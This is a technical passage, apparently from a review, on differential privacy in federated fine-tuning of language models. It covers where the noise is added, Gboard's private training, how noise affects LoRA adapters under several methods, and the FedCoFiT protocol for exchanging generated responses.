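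In this algorithm, the server receives every clipped update before noise is added, so the privacy guarantee protects users from one another and from the public, but not from the server.

### Who adds the noise

Clients who don't trust the server can add the noise themselves. Ahmadi and colleagues call this local DP, as opposed to central DP, in which a trusted server adds the noise. If each of K clients adds noise with standard deviation zC to its own update, the noise partly cancels when the updates are summed, and the total has a standard deviation of √K × zC. The noise in the average then has a standard deviation of zC/√K. A trusted server adds noise with standard deviation zC only once, to the sum, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of zC/K.

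Secure aggregation makes the smaller amount of noise possible without a trusted server. Each client adds noise with standard deviation zC/√K, so the total noise has standard deviation zC. One client's noise alone is too weak to protect its update, but the server sees only the sum of the noisy updates.

| Who adds the noise | Whom a client has to trust | Noise in the average | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
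|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, in full | Nobody else | zC/√K | 0.32 zC | 0.032 zC |
| The server, once | The server | zC/K | 0.1 zC | 0.001 zC |
| Each client, a share | The protocol and enough other clients | zC/K | 0.1 zC | 0.001 zC |

If participants trust nobody and each adds the full noise, their average therefore has more noise than it would with a trusted server, 3.2 times as much for ten hospitals and 32 times as much for a thousand phones. The thousand phones get an average as noisy as 32 phones would get with a trusted server.

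When ten hospitals each add a share of the noise, five of them can collude with the server and subtract their own shares, which leaves half the variance. The ρ of the other five then doubles, so an ε of 2.5 becomes 3.6. The same happens if five hospitals drop out after the others have added their shares, unless the protocol compensates for the missing noise.

Hospitals that run DP-SGD could also add less noise this way, but they would have to aggregate their gradients securely at every step, because a hospital that trains alone for several steps needs full noise in each one. All of these savings require messages that the server can add up, so they don't apply to generated text.

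### Keyboards on phones

The largest known use of private federated training is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Its language models are tiny, with around 6 million parameters, and they suggest and correct words as people type.

DP federated averaging relies on random sampling, which isn't possible with phones because they take part only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Google therefore switched to DP-FTRL, as *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains. The privacy guarantee of DP-FTRL depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it takes part again, which a timer on the phone can control.

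DP-FTRL makes up for the lost sampling by using noise in later rounds to cancel some of the noise from earlier ones. Suppose there are two rounds, with independent noises n₁ and n₂ of equal size. The model contains the sum of both updates, so adding n₁ in the first round and n₂ in the second gives an error of n₁ + n₂, which is 1.41 times the noise of one round. If the server instead adds n₂ − ½n₁ in the second round, the total error is ½n₁ + n₂, or 1.12 times. However, anyone who sees both rounds can add half of the first result to the second. This removes n₁ and leaves half of the first round's update in the sum, which reveals more about the phones in that round. To compensate, the server has to raise all the noise by 12%, which brings the error to 1.25 times, still below 1.41. The advantage grows with the number of rounds.

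McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, developed a version that needs little memory and give the user-level guarantees of several launched models. These four show how much the guarantee depends on the size of the crowd:

| Language | Estimated phones | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 1.2 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2.7 |
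| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 4.0 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 8.2 |

A phone in Brazil took part at most once in about 2,000 rounds, while a phone in Portugal could take part up to six times in 320 rounds. Most rounds used about 6,500 phones. Among the launched models, the one for Mexican Spanish had the weakest privacy guarantee, at 11.6. By May 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's older federated language models with differentially private ones.

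These guarantees assume an honest server. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the system as central DP with a trusted server. Google has also used secure aggregation and split the noise among the phones, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), but phone owners could not check what the server ran.

Daly and colleagues describe a replacement that outsiders can check. Phones encrypt their training text and upload it. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it, and they run inside trusted execution environments, which are processors that isolate a program's memory and certify which code is running. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested a larger role for such hardware. The new system hardly qualifies as federated learning under the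 usual definition, in which clients train locally, but Google now defines the term by clients' control over their data.

The new system also needs less noise because all the text arrives before training starts, which lets the program spread each phone's turns evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone took part at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with up to 8 times and as little as 561 rounds apart in the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model with ρ = 0.641. By Bun and Steinke's formula at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this threefold drop in ρ lowers ε by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

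Clients now have to trust the chip makers, and someone has to read the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. So far, they have trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

SwiftKey, another phone keyboard, fine-tunes a scaled-down GPT-2 on typing data with DP. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports small but consistent gains over the model SwiftKey had in production. The smallest versions of the fine-tuned model take up 6 MB, so this too is evidence about very small models.

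### Larger models and smaller crowds

Results are much worse for a billion-parameter model and a thousand clients. Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1B with user-level DP and rank-8 LoRA adapters, and the server added the noise once. They measured accuracy on three standard tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

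| Task | Chance | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 92.3% | 86.4% | 78.1% | 67.7% |
| QNLI | 50% | 83.2% | 67.9% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| MNLI | 33% | 76.6% | not tested | 46.3% | not tested |

These results come from DP-LAC, the paper's own method. With an ordinary fixed threshold of C = 8, accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 2 was only 55.8%.

Choosing C is much of the difficulty. The noise is proportional to C, so a large threshold obscures the updates with noise, while a small one distorts them. Trying several thresholds on private data uses up privacy budget. In DP-LAC, the clients instead vote on a threshold in the first round, and the server adds noise to the vote counts. The server then lowers C whenever the model's loss on a public validation set falls, which uses no privacy budget because it involves no private data. The vote isn't very accurate, though.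 When Mehmood and colleagues searched for the best threshold without any privacy protection, accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 4 rose from 78.1% to 86.8%. Over half of the lost accuracy at that ε thus came from a poor threshold rather than from noise that the guarantee requires. LoRA adds another difficulty because the noise enters two matrices that the model multiplies together.

With only a few clients, user-level noise is unworkable, and each client has to protect its own records. One advantage of client-side noise is that each client can choose its own ε. Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025) tried this in *FedMentor* with three clients, each holding a different set of social-media posts about mental health. They set ε to 0.5 for posts about interpersonal risk factors, 1.5 for posts about wellness and 2.0 for posts about stress, and reported that text quality stayed close to that of training without DP.

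Their algorithm doesn't support those values of ε, because it never clips. The strongest noise it initially adds for the most sensitive dataset has a standard deviation of 0.024. For that noise to give ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ even in a single round, the protected unit must change the whole adapter by no more than about 0.003 in Euclidean norm, and the algorithm doesn't enforce this limit. The server also cuts the noise by a fifth whenever quality falls below a threshold. Sarwar and Roy Dipta acknowledge that they did not account for composition over the eight rounds or test any attacks.

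The quality scores are also hard to interpret. When Sarwar and Roy Dipta raised the ε of the most sensitive dataset from 0.1 to 1.0, which cuts that client's noise to a tenth, all three scores they reported for Qwen3-0.6B stayed the same. Because the scores didn't respond to a tenfold change in noise, they can't be used to show that privacy caused little loss of quality.

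## Why noise harms LoRA and how methods reduce the harm

A LoRA adapter changes the model through the product BA, so multiplying the two matrices can amplify the noise that private training adds to them. Federated training introduces another error when it averages B and A separately, because the product of the averages doesn't equal the average of the products. Most proposed fixes avoid training both matrices at the same time.

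### How the noise multiplies

Call the noise in the two matrices N_B and N_A. The model then receives

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

BA is the client's intended update. B·N_A is the noise in A after it passes through the trained B, and N_B·A is the noise in B applied to the embedding after it passes through the trained A. These two terms grow in proportion to the noise. N_B·N_A grows with the square of the noise and contains nothing the client learned.

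Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3. Noise of 0.1 in both gives

2.1 × 3.1 = 6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.01,

and the product of the noises is negligible. Noise of 10 in both gives

12 × 13 = 6 + 20 + 30 + 100,

and the product is larger than everything else combined.

In real training, B starts at zero. The gradient of A is then zero too, because each of its terms contains B. DP-SGD still adds the full amount of noise to A, so the first step changes A by noise alone.

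*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives when the product of the two noise matrices, N_B·N_A, becomes larger than the other noise terms, B·N_A and N_B·A. Suppose a square layer has width d, its adapter has rank r, and the noise added to each entry of B and A has standard deviation s. In the paper's derivation, B·N_A and N_B·A together have an average squared length of s²d(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries, and N_B·N_A has one of s⁴d²r. While B is still close to zero, the product is therefore larger once s exceeds the size of a typical entry of A.

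In *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that at ε = 6, LoRA would have about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning. Their comparison adds the noise directly to B and A, which exaggerates the effect of a single step. In training, a client divides the noise by the batch size (200 in their experiments) and multiplies it by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping threshold of 2, both of which they tried, one step adds noise of only about 0.001 to each entry. But over their 10,000 steps, this builds up to about 0.06, even after averaging over three clients. The entries of A usually start at a few hundredths, so by then the product of the noise in B and the noise in A matters.

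### Why averaging the matrices goes wrong

The aggregation error occurs even without noise. Suppose one hospital has B = 2 and A = 3, and another has B = 4 and A = 1. Their updates are 6 and 4, which average 5. But a server that averages the matrices separately gets B = 3 and A = 2, whose product is 6.

The error can be much worse. If one hospital has B = A = 1 and the other has B = A = −1, both have learned the same update, BA = 1, but averaging B and A separately gives an update of 0. Such extreme cases are unlikely because all clients start each round from the same matrices. Wen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the separately averaged update and the true average, where 1 means the two point the same way. Without DP, it was typically between 0.92 and 0.96.

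For any number of clients, the true average differs from the server's result by the average of (B_k − B̄)(A_k − Ā), where B_k and A_k are client k's matrices and B̄ and Ā are the averages across clients. The error is zero if all clients have the same A or the same B, and several fixes rely on this. Response-sharing protocols avoid the error because their server never averages matrices.

Exact averaging removes the aggregation error but leaves a larger noise product when both matrices are noisy. If the server averages ten hospitals' matrices separately, N_B and N_A each shrink by a factor of √10, so their product shrinks by a factor of 10. If it averages the ten products instead, the noise product shrinks only by a factor of √10, which leaves it about three times as large.

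### Training both matrices, or only one

DP-LoRA, a 2023 method by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, has both problems. Clients train both matrices with noisy gradients, and the server averages each matrix separately. With five clients and Llama-7B, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 71.3% without DP to 66.6% at a record-level ε of 10 and 54.9% at ε = 2. On LiveQA, a set of medical questions, the score fell from 69.4 to 66.1 and 55.9 at the same ε values.

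These numbers are weak evidence because the method clips the average gradient of a batch, so one record can have more influence than the stated ε allows. The results are also inconsistent. At rank 512 and ε = 8, Liu, Zhu and colleagues report 66.3% on BoolQ in one experiment and 76.4% in another, although the stated privacy settings differ only in δ.

Sun and colleagues proposed a simple repair, FFA-LoRA, in 2024. Every client keeps the same random A, which never changes, and trains only B. The noisy update is then

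(B + N_B)A = BA + N_B·A,

with no product of noises. The averaging is exact because all clients have the same A, and each upload is half the size.

The price is a less flexible adapter. At rank 8 in a layer 1,024 numbers wide, A reduces each embedding to eight random combinations of its numbers, and training can't choose better ones. If two embeddings differ only in ways that A ignores, no choice of B can make the adapter treat them differently. (FISGuard, the defence against the span test, also freezes A but computes it from public text, which should lose less of what matters.)

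Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, using three clients. The privacy guarantee is record-level and covers each update before it reaches the server.

| Task | Matrices trained | No DP | ε = 6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Both | 82.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| MNLI | B only | 85.1% | 78.8% | 75.1% |
| QNLI | Both | 89.0% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
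| QNLI | B only | 90.4% | 87.3% | 81.5% |
| SST-2 | Both | 94.3% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| SST-2 | B only | 94.3% | 93.7% | 92.5% |

Freezing A made a large difference only on MNLI, where training both matrices at ε = 1 did no better than guessing among the three answers. MNLI also had the most uneven data, since 90% of each client's examples had the same answer. Even without noise, MNLI results had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across 20 runs when both matrices were trained, compared with 1.1 when only B was trained. The failure at ε = 1 therefore probably reflects noise and uneven data together.

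When there is less noise, the flexibility lost by freezing A can outweigh the benefit. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) tested client-level DP on Reddit posts and on FLAIR, an image dataset, and found plain LoRA more accurate than FFA-LoRA on both. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) tested RoBERTa-Large with six clients and a trusted server that added the noise, and aimed at record-level protection. Averaged over four language tasks, training both matrices scored 86.3% at ε = 9, compared with 85.5% for freezing A. At ε = 3, which requires more noise, freezing A scored higher, with 85.0% compared with 83.5%.

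### Training the matrices in turn

In RoLoRA (2025), all clients train B with A fixed in one round, then train A with B fixed in the next. Averaging is exact because the fixed matrix is the same for every client. Unlike in FFA-LoRA, A can learn new directions. But each matrix stays fixed for a whole round while the clients take many steps on the other.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, shortened the cycle. In their method, LA-LoRA, each client alternates within its local training:

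1. On odd steps, the client computes a noisy gradient of B with DP-SGD.
2. It smooths the noisy gradient and uses the result to update B.
3. On even steps, it does the same for A.
4. After 20 steps, it sends both matrices to the server, which averages them separately.

The shorter cycle brings back the aggregation error, because both matrices now differ between clients when the server averages them.

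Neither kind of alternation permanently removes the product of noises. After a noisy update to B and then one to A, the model again contains (B + N_B)(A + N_A). Liu, Miao and colleagues claim only that no such product arises within a single step. Alternation still helps because each matrix receives noise in only half of the steps, which halves the typical size of the accumulated product. The client also computes the gradient of A after the noise has entered B, so training can partly correct for that noise.

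The smoothing replaces each number in the noisy gradient with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours, using weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. An isolated spike of 16 becomes 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. If the noise is independent, smoothing cuts its standard deviation to 52% of the original. Smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the client applies it to a gradient that is already private and the post-processing rule therefore covers it.

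Smoothing also blurs the true gradient. It improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if neighbouring parameters tend to have similar gradients, but the order of features in a language model is largely arbitrary. On QNLI at ε = 3, smoothing alone raised accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%, alternation alone to 88.9%, and both together to 89.8%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested all four methods with noise, including RoLoRA, which was originally designed without it. The language results below are for RoBERTa-Base, a 125-million-parameter model, with 20 clients. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The last column shows results for Swin-B, an image model, with eight clients on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model identifies which of 200 kinds of object a picture shows. The stated guarantee is a record-level ε of 1.

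| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA | 90.7% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 30.2% |
| FFA-LoRA | 91.1% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 39.3% |
| RoLoRA | 92.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| LA-LoRA | 92.7% | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.4% | 60.7% |

The paper's headline result, a 16.83-point gain over RoLoRA, is for images. On the four language tasks, the gain was 0.3 to 2.5 points. With Llama-2-7B, the average over these tasks rose from 88.7% to 89.4%.

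Even the image result may have little to do with noise. When clients trained both matrices, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 81.4% without DP, 30.6% at ε = 3 and 30.2% at ε = 1. Accuracy barely changed between the two private runs, although the noise almost tripled, so most of the 51-point loss probably comes from another part of private training, such as clipping. Uneven data seems to increase the loss. On CIFAR-100, another image task, a smaller Swin model reached 76.1% when one party held all the data and 45.4% in the federation, with the same clipping and noise settings.

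Liu, Miao and colleagues report ε only for protection against outsiders. By their theorem, ε against the server is √(N/q) times as large, where N is the number of clients and q is the fraction that takes part in each round. With 20 clients and a fifth of them in each round, ε = 1 against outsiders becomes ε = 10 against the server. Sun and colleagues' ε already applies to the server, so the same ε means much weaker protection in Liu, Miao and colleagues' experiments. The weaker protection, together with less uneven data, may be why training both matrices reached 79.9% on MNLI in those experiments instead of collapsing.

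### Rebuilding the matrices on the server

Wen and colleagues set out to keep A trainable without adding noise to both matrices. In the private version of their method, FedASK, each round works as follows:

1. The server sends every client the current A and B, together with a shared random matrix Ω that has at least as many columns as the adapter's rank.
2. Each client trains B with DP-SGD and leaves A fixed.
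3. Each client sends BAΩ, a compressed sketch of its update.
4. The server adds up the sketches, finds a set of perpendicular directions Q that spans the sum, and sends Q to the clients.
5. Each client sends AᵀBᵀQ, which describes its update along those directions.
6. The server adds up these messages and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by strength. It builds the new B and A from the strongest ones.

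Without differential privacy, clients train both LoRA matrices, and the procedure recovers the average of the clients' matrix products almost exactly without anyone sending a full-size matrix. This requires a second exchange of messages in every round.

The private version of FedASK is less powerful than Wen and colleagues suggest when they write that the server's updates to A overcome the limits of methods that fix A. If every client leaves A fixed during training, every row of every BA is a combination of the rows of A. The server can recombine and rescale those rows, but it can't add a direction that A didn't contain. At rank 1, the new A is a multiple of the old one. The adapter therefore stays within the directions of the initial A, as in FFA-LoRA. The sketches aren't needed for exact averaging either, because with a common A the server could average B directly.

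FedASK still scored higher in the experiments, which aimed at record-level protection for the final model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-13B solved 22.7% with FedASK at ε = 1, compared with 15.5% for training both matrices and 14.2% for FFA-LoRA. Wen and colleagues describe the 7.2-point gain over training both matrices as a 46% improvement. Without DP, FedASK solved 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-2-7B at ε = 1 averaged 45.8% over five runs with FedASK and 44.2% with FFA-LoRA, whose standard error was 1.4 points. The gains may come from rescaling A, which makes later steps larger along the directions that the adapter already uses most.

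In FedPower, the method of Tran and colleagues, a trusted server computes BA for each client, clips the product, averages the clipped products exactly, and adds noise while splitting the result into a new B and A. In their experiments, FedPower averaged 87.1% at ε = 9 and 85.2% at the stricter ε = 3, where it beat freezing A by only 0.2 points.

Tran and colleagues' privacy proof has a gap. They show that the matrices they release have length at most C before noise is added, and they use C as the sensitivity. But two matrices of length C that point in opposite directions are 2C apart, so the sensitivity can be as large as 2C and the noise may be too small for the stated ε.

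### Adding noise to finished matrices

*DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound. Clients train both matrices without noise, clip the finished B and A separately to length C, and add noise to each before sending them. The server places the clients' B matrices side by side and stacks their A matrices vertically. Multiplying the two combined matrices gives exactly the sum of the noisy products, but the adapter's rank grows with the number of clients. Ten hospitals with rank-32 adapters would get back an adapter of rank 320.

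Xu and colleagues use a sensitivity of C, but the correct value is 2C, so their noise is half of what their ε requires. With the correct value, the noise in one round would protect a client's entire dataset, as in DP federated averaging, which is more than the single example they set out to protect.

A larger problem is that they don't add up the privacy loss over rounds. They set ε to 25 and calculate the noise with the formula

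σ = C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

whose standard proof covers only ε below 1. Their measurements show how they spent this budget. At rank 32, they report a variance of 151.47 for the noisy update. With C = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and two clients per round, the product N_B·N_A alone should have a variance of 151.4 if each matrix gets the full ε of 25 in a single round. They evidently didn't divide the budget between the two matrices or over the 200 rounds.

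With 20 clients and two chosen at random in each round, each client takes part in about 20 rounds. Even if the sensitivity were C, Bun and Steinke's formula would give a total ε of about 690 for one pair of matrices. With a sensitivity of 2C, the total is about 2,400. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and putting adapters in more than one of them would raise the total further.

Even at this very large ε, the noise is much larger than what the clients learned. Clipping B and A to 0.1 limits the length of their product to 0.01, or 0.02 for two clients together. The noise product has a length of about 12.3 (the square root of 151), roughly 600 times that limit. With ordinary federated averaging as the baseline, the MMLU score fell only from 44.6% to 42.5%. Llama-2-7B scores about 45% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, so this result probably shows that the base model tolerates the noise, and it is weak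 evidence about whether the model learned anything from the clients. On CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, the score fell from 38.1% to 22.7%.

An update can be almost pure noise and still have a very weak privacy guarantee. The model receives the noise in all 131,072 entries of A at once, but an attacker who knows how a particular record would move A can measure the update along that one direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.019 and the signal can be as large as 0.2.

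## How clients learn from each other's generated responses

When clients exchange outputs instead of matrices, each client trains its own model to reproduce some combination of the others' outputs. With this method, the clients' adapters can differ in shape.

### From probabilities to text

Researchers first had clients learn from each other's outputs using classifiers, mainly to save bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh et al., 2018) introduced federated distillation, in which each device averages its model's output over its private examples of each class and sends only the averages. With ten classes, each device sends 100 numbers per round instead of about 1.2 million model parameters. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) used public data instead. Ten participants with differently built networks sent their class scores for public images, the server averaged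 the scores, and each participant trained its network towards the average. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (Sattler, Marban et al., 2020) compressed the probabilities that clients send by rounding them to a few bits. *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek et al., 2023) proposed FedCT, in which clients send only the most likely class for each public example, called a "hard label", and the server takes a majority vote. In membership tests, these labels leaked less than probabilities did.

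Sharing probabilities takes a lot of bandwidth when a model writes text, because the model assigns one to every token in its vocabulary at every position. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) calculates that sending GPT-2's scores for one next token on each of 2,048 texts takes 393 MiB per client per round, which is not far below the size of the smallest GPT-2. A 128-token answer would require scores at 128 positions. Sharing probabilities between models with different vocabularies also requires matching their tokens first. *FedMKT* (2024) pairs "utilize" in one vocabulary with "util" and "ize" in another. Sharing plain text avoids both problems. In *Federated In-Context LLM Agent Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), clients exchange written guides to software tools, which the models read as part of their prompts.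 In *Federated In-Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), clients and a server refine answers to questions over several rounds. Neither method sends model parameters. In FedCoFiT, a 2026 protocol by Abourayya and colleagues, clients fine-tune their models on the text they receive.

### One round of FedCoFiT

With ten hospitals, a round works as follows:

1. Each hospital trains its LoRA adapter on its own notes.
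2. It runs its model on every public prompt and sends the responses to the server.
3. The server passes each response through a sentence encoder, a small model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and scales the list to length 1.
4. For each prompt, the server groups responses with similar meanings and sets isolated ones aside as outliers.
5. It averages the embeddings in the largest group and picks the response closest to that average as the consensus response.
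6. It sends every hospital the prompts with their consensus responses.
7. Each hospital trains on its notes and the consensus responses together.

The hospitals therefore use their private notes twice in each round. The formula for the last step gives equal weight to the average loss on the notes and the average loss on the consensus responses. With 5,000 notes and 500 prompts, one consensus response counts as much as ten notes.

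Suppose a public prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an invented case. A 71-year-old man had a cough and fever for three days, an X-ray showed a shadow on his right lung, and he went home on amoxicillin. Five hospitals respond. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but with only two, each embedding of length 1 is just a direction:

| Hospital | Response | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right-sided pneumonia, sent home on amoxicillin. | 10° |
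| B | Pneumonia in the right lung; discharged with amoxicillin. | 0° |
| C | An older man with a chest infection went home on antibiotics. | 25° |
| D | Possible tuberculosis, sputum test pending. | 80° |
| E | Thank you for referring this patient. | 150° |

FedCoFiT measures the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If the server groups responses less than 0.1 apart, neighbours can be up to about 26° apart. A, B and C form a group, while D and E are outliers. The group's average embedding is at about 12°. A is closest to it, at 2° away, compared with 12° for B and 13° for C. The server therefore sends out A's sentence unchanged, and all five hospitals train their models to give it in response to this prompt.

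The server has fixed rules for less clear cases. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one whose members are closer together. If every response is an outlier, it picks the one closest to the overall average. In a group of two, both responses are equally close to the average, so the server picks the shorter one.

Training on A's sentence should help hospital E, whose model produced the opening of a letter instead of a summary. It would also teach D's model to stop suggesting tuberculosis, even if D were right, because the server measures agreement and cannot check facts. *FedVP* (2026) addresses this weakness by having clients train verifiers, models that judge whether an answer is correct, on private questions with known answers. The clients then contribute their verifiers to a pool that chooses among candidate responses, so this design shares weights again.

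### How much communication it saves

FedCoFiT's messages grow with the number of prompts and the length of the answers but not with the size of the model. With ten clients, the example from Abourayya and colleagues (1,024 prompts, 128 tokens per answer, two bytes per token) has a total upload and download of

2 × 10 × 1,024 × 128 × 2 = 5,242,880 bytes,

or 5.0 MiB. They compare this with rank-32 adapters for Llama 3.1 405B, which take 1,008 MiB if two matrices per layer have adapters and 5,229 MiB if all the attention and feed-forward matrices do. From this they conclude that FedCoFiT reduces communication by a factor of 194 to 1,006.

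The comparison understates the saving about tenfold. The text figure covers all ten clients, but the adapter figures cover only one. The paper's general formula for adapters does include the number of clients, but the worked example leaves it out. For a single client, the upload and download per round are:

| Model | Matrices with adapters | Adapters | Responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Two per layer | 100 MiB | 0.5 MiB | 200 |
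| Llama 2 13B | All attention and feed-forward | 477 MiB | 0.5 MiB | 955 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Two per layer | 1,008 MiB | 0.5 MiB | 2,016 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All attention and feed-forward | 5,229 MiB | 0.5 MiB | 10,458 |

Two bytes per token is a slight underestimate, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. Clients with different vocabularies would have to send plain text, which takes roughly four bytes per token in uncompressed English. That would halve the ratios, but the saving would still be very large.

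How much the saving matters depends on the connection speed. At 100 megabits per second, 1,008 MiB takes about 85 seconds to upload, which is little compared with the time needed to fine-tune a 405B model. Dubey and Huo have remote clinics and ships in mind, where a satellite link may carry only 352 kilobits per second. At that speed, uploading the smaller 405B adapter would take over three hours, while uploading the responses would take about six seconds.

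### How well the models learn

Abourayya and colleagues tested FedCoFiT with ten clients on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and on LLaMA-7B, and with five clients on Llama-2-13B. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are small by current standards. The 405B model appears only in the cost calculation. None of the runs used DP noise. The paper includes a privacy theorem for a private variant, DP-FedCoFiT, but does not test that variant.

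The clients answered 500 public prompts per round and used rank-32 adapters. They ran three rounds before IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, two before MMLU, and one before MT-Bench, in which a language model grades a chatbot's answers out of ten. The paper compares FedCoFiT with a model trained on all the clients' data in one place and with three ways of combining adapters. FedIT averages B and A separately, which causes the aggregation error. FLoRA avoids the error by stacking the clients' matrices, and FlexLoRA rebuilds the adapters with a singular value decomposition.

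Each test followed fine-tuning on one of two datasets. These are the results for Dolly-15K (IFEval), Wizard (MMLU) and ShareGPT (MT-Bench):

| Model | Test | Pooled data | FedIT | FlexLoRA | FLoRA | FedCoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | IFEval | 49.3 | 43.8 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| TinyLlama | MMLU | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 22.6 |
| TinyLlama | MT-Bench | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.73 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
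| LLaMA-7B | IFEval | 54.2 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | MMLU | 34.3 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | MT-Bench | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | IFEval | 58.7 | 52.4 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 43.3 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | MT-Bench | 5.86 | 5.93 | 5.97 | 6.03 | 6.12 |

Over all 18 combinations of model and dataset, FedCoFiT scored higher than FedIT and FlexLoRA every time and higher than FLoRA nine times. It was never more than about a point from FLoRA. In the LLaMA-7B runs on Dolly-15K, the clients together exchanged 0.006 GB over three rounds with FedCoFiT, 3.13 GB with FedIT and 20.63 GB with FLoRA. (These totals do count every client.)

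FedCoFiT did about as well as the best adapter method with far less communication, but differences of a point or less mean little in these results. FedCoFiT beat training on the pooled data in 15 of the 18 combinations, although pooled training normally sets the upper limit. The scores have no error bars, and TinyLlama's IFEval score ranged from 51.1 to 52.5 when only the sentence encoder changed. TinyLlama's MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and LLaMA-7B's are about the same as before fine-tuning.

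The paper also doesn't test clients that train alone, so it is hard to tell how much they gained from one another. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the public prompts for TinyLlama on Dolly-15K. With 500 to 1,000 prompts, the IFEval score stayed at about 51, but with 100 or fewer it fell to about 48. Replacing the 500 prompts with instructions from two other datasets made little difference, but with 500 chat-style prompts from ShareGPT the score dropped to 46.9, lower than with 50 instruction prompts. Abourayya and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of responses that chat prompts produce, which weakens agreement. The exchange evidently affects what the models learn, and unsuitable prompts can make it harmful.

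How the server chooses a response also affects the score. On the same task, the usual rule scored 51.1. Picking a random response from the largest group scored 50.1, and picking the most central of all responses without grouping them scored 48.2.

In the main experiments, the public prompts came from the same dataset as the private training data. For the hospitals, this would be like having 500 real clinical notes that everyone was allowed to read. In practice, hospitals would have to write suitable prompts or find them elsewhere, and the ShareGPT result suggests that a poor choice could lower scores by several points.

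FedCoFiT should also work for clients with different models, but the experiments only partly test this because every client started from the same base model. When TinyLlama clients used adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32, FedCoFiT scored highest on all six datasets, while FedIT could not run. Dubey and Huo did train one model from the outputs of clients with different base models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but they used token scores instead of text. They also found that averaging parameters gives a more accurate model when all clients have the same architecture.

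### What each observer sees

| Observer | With shared adapters | With FedCoFiT |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's adapter in each round, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Every client's response to every prompt in each round, with the sender's identity |
| Another client | The combined adapter | The winning response to each prompt, word for word, without the sender's name |
| Later user | The shared final model | The model of whichever client makes its own available |

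With ten hospitals, 500 prompts and three rounds, the server collects 15,000 responses, 1,500 from each hospital. It can compare a hospital's answers with those of the other nine and its own answers from earlier rounds. In the example, D's suggestion of tuberculosis never reaches the other hospitals, but the server's operator can read it and might guess that D treats many tuberculosis patients.

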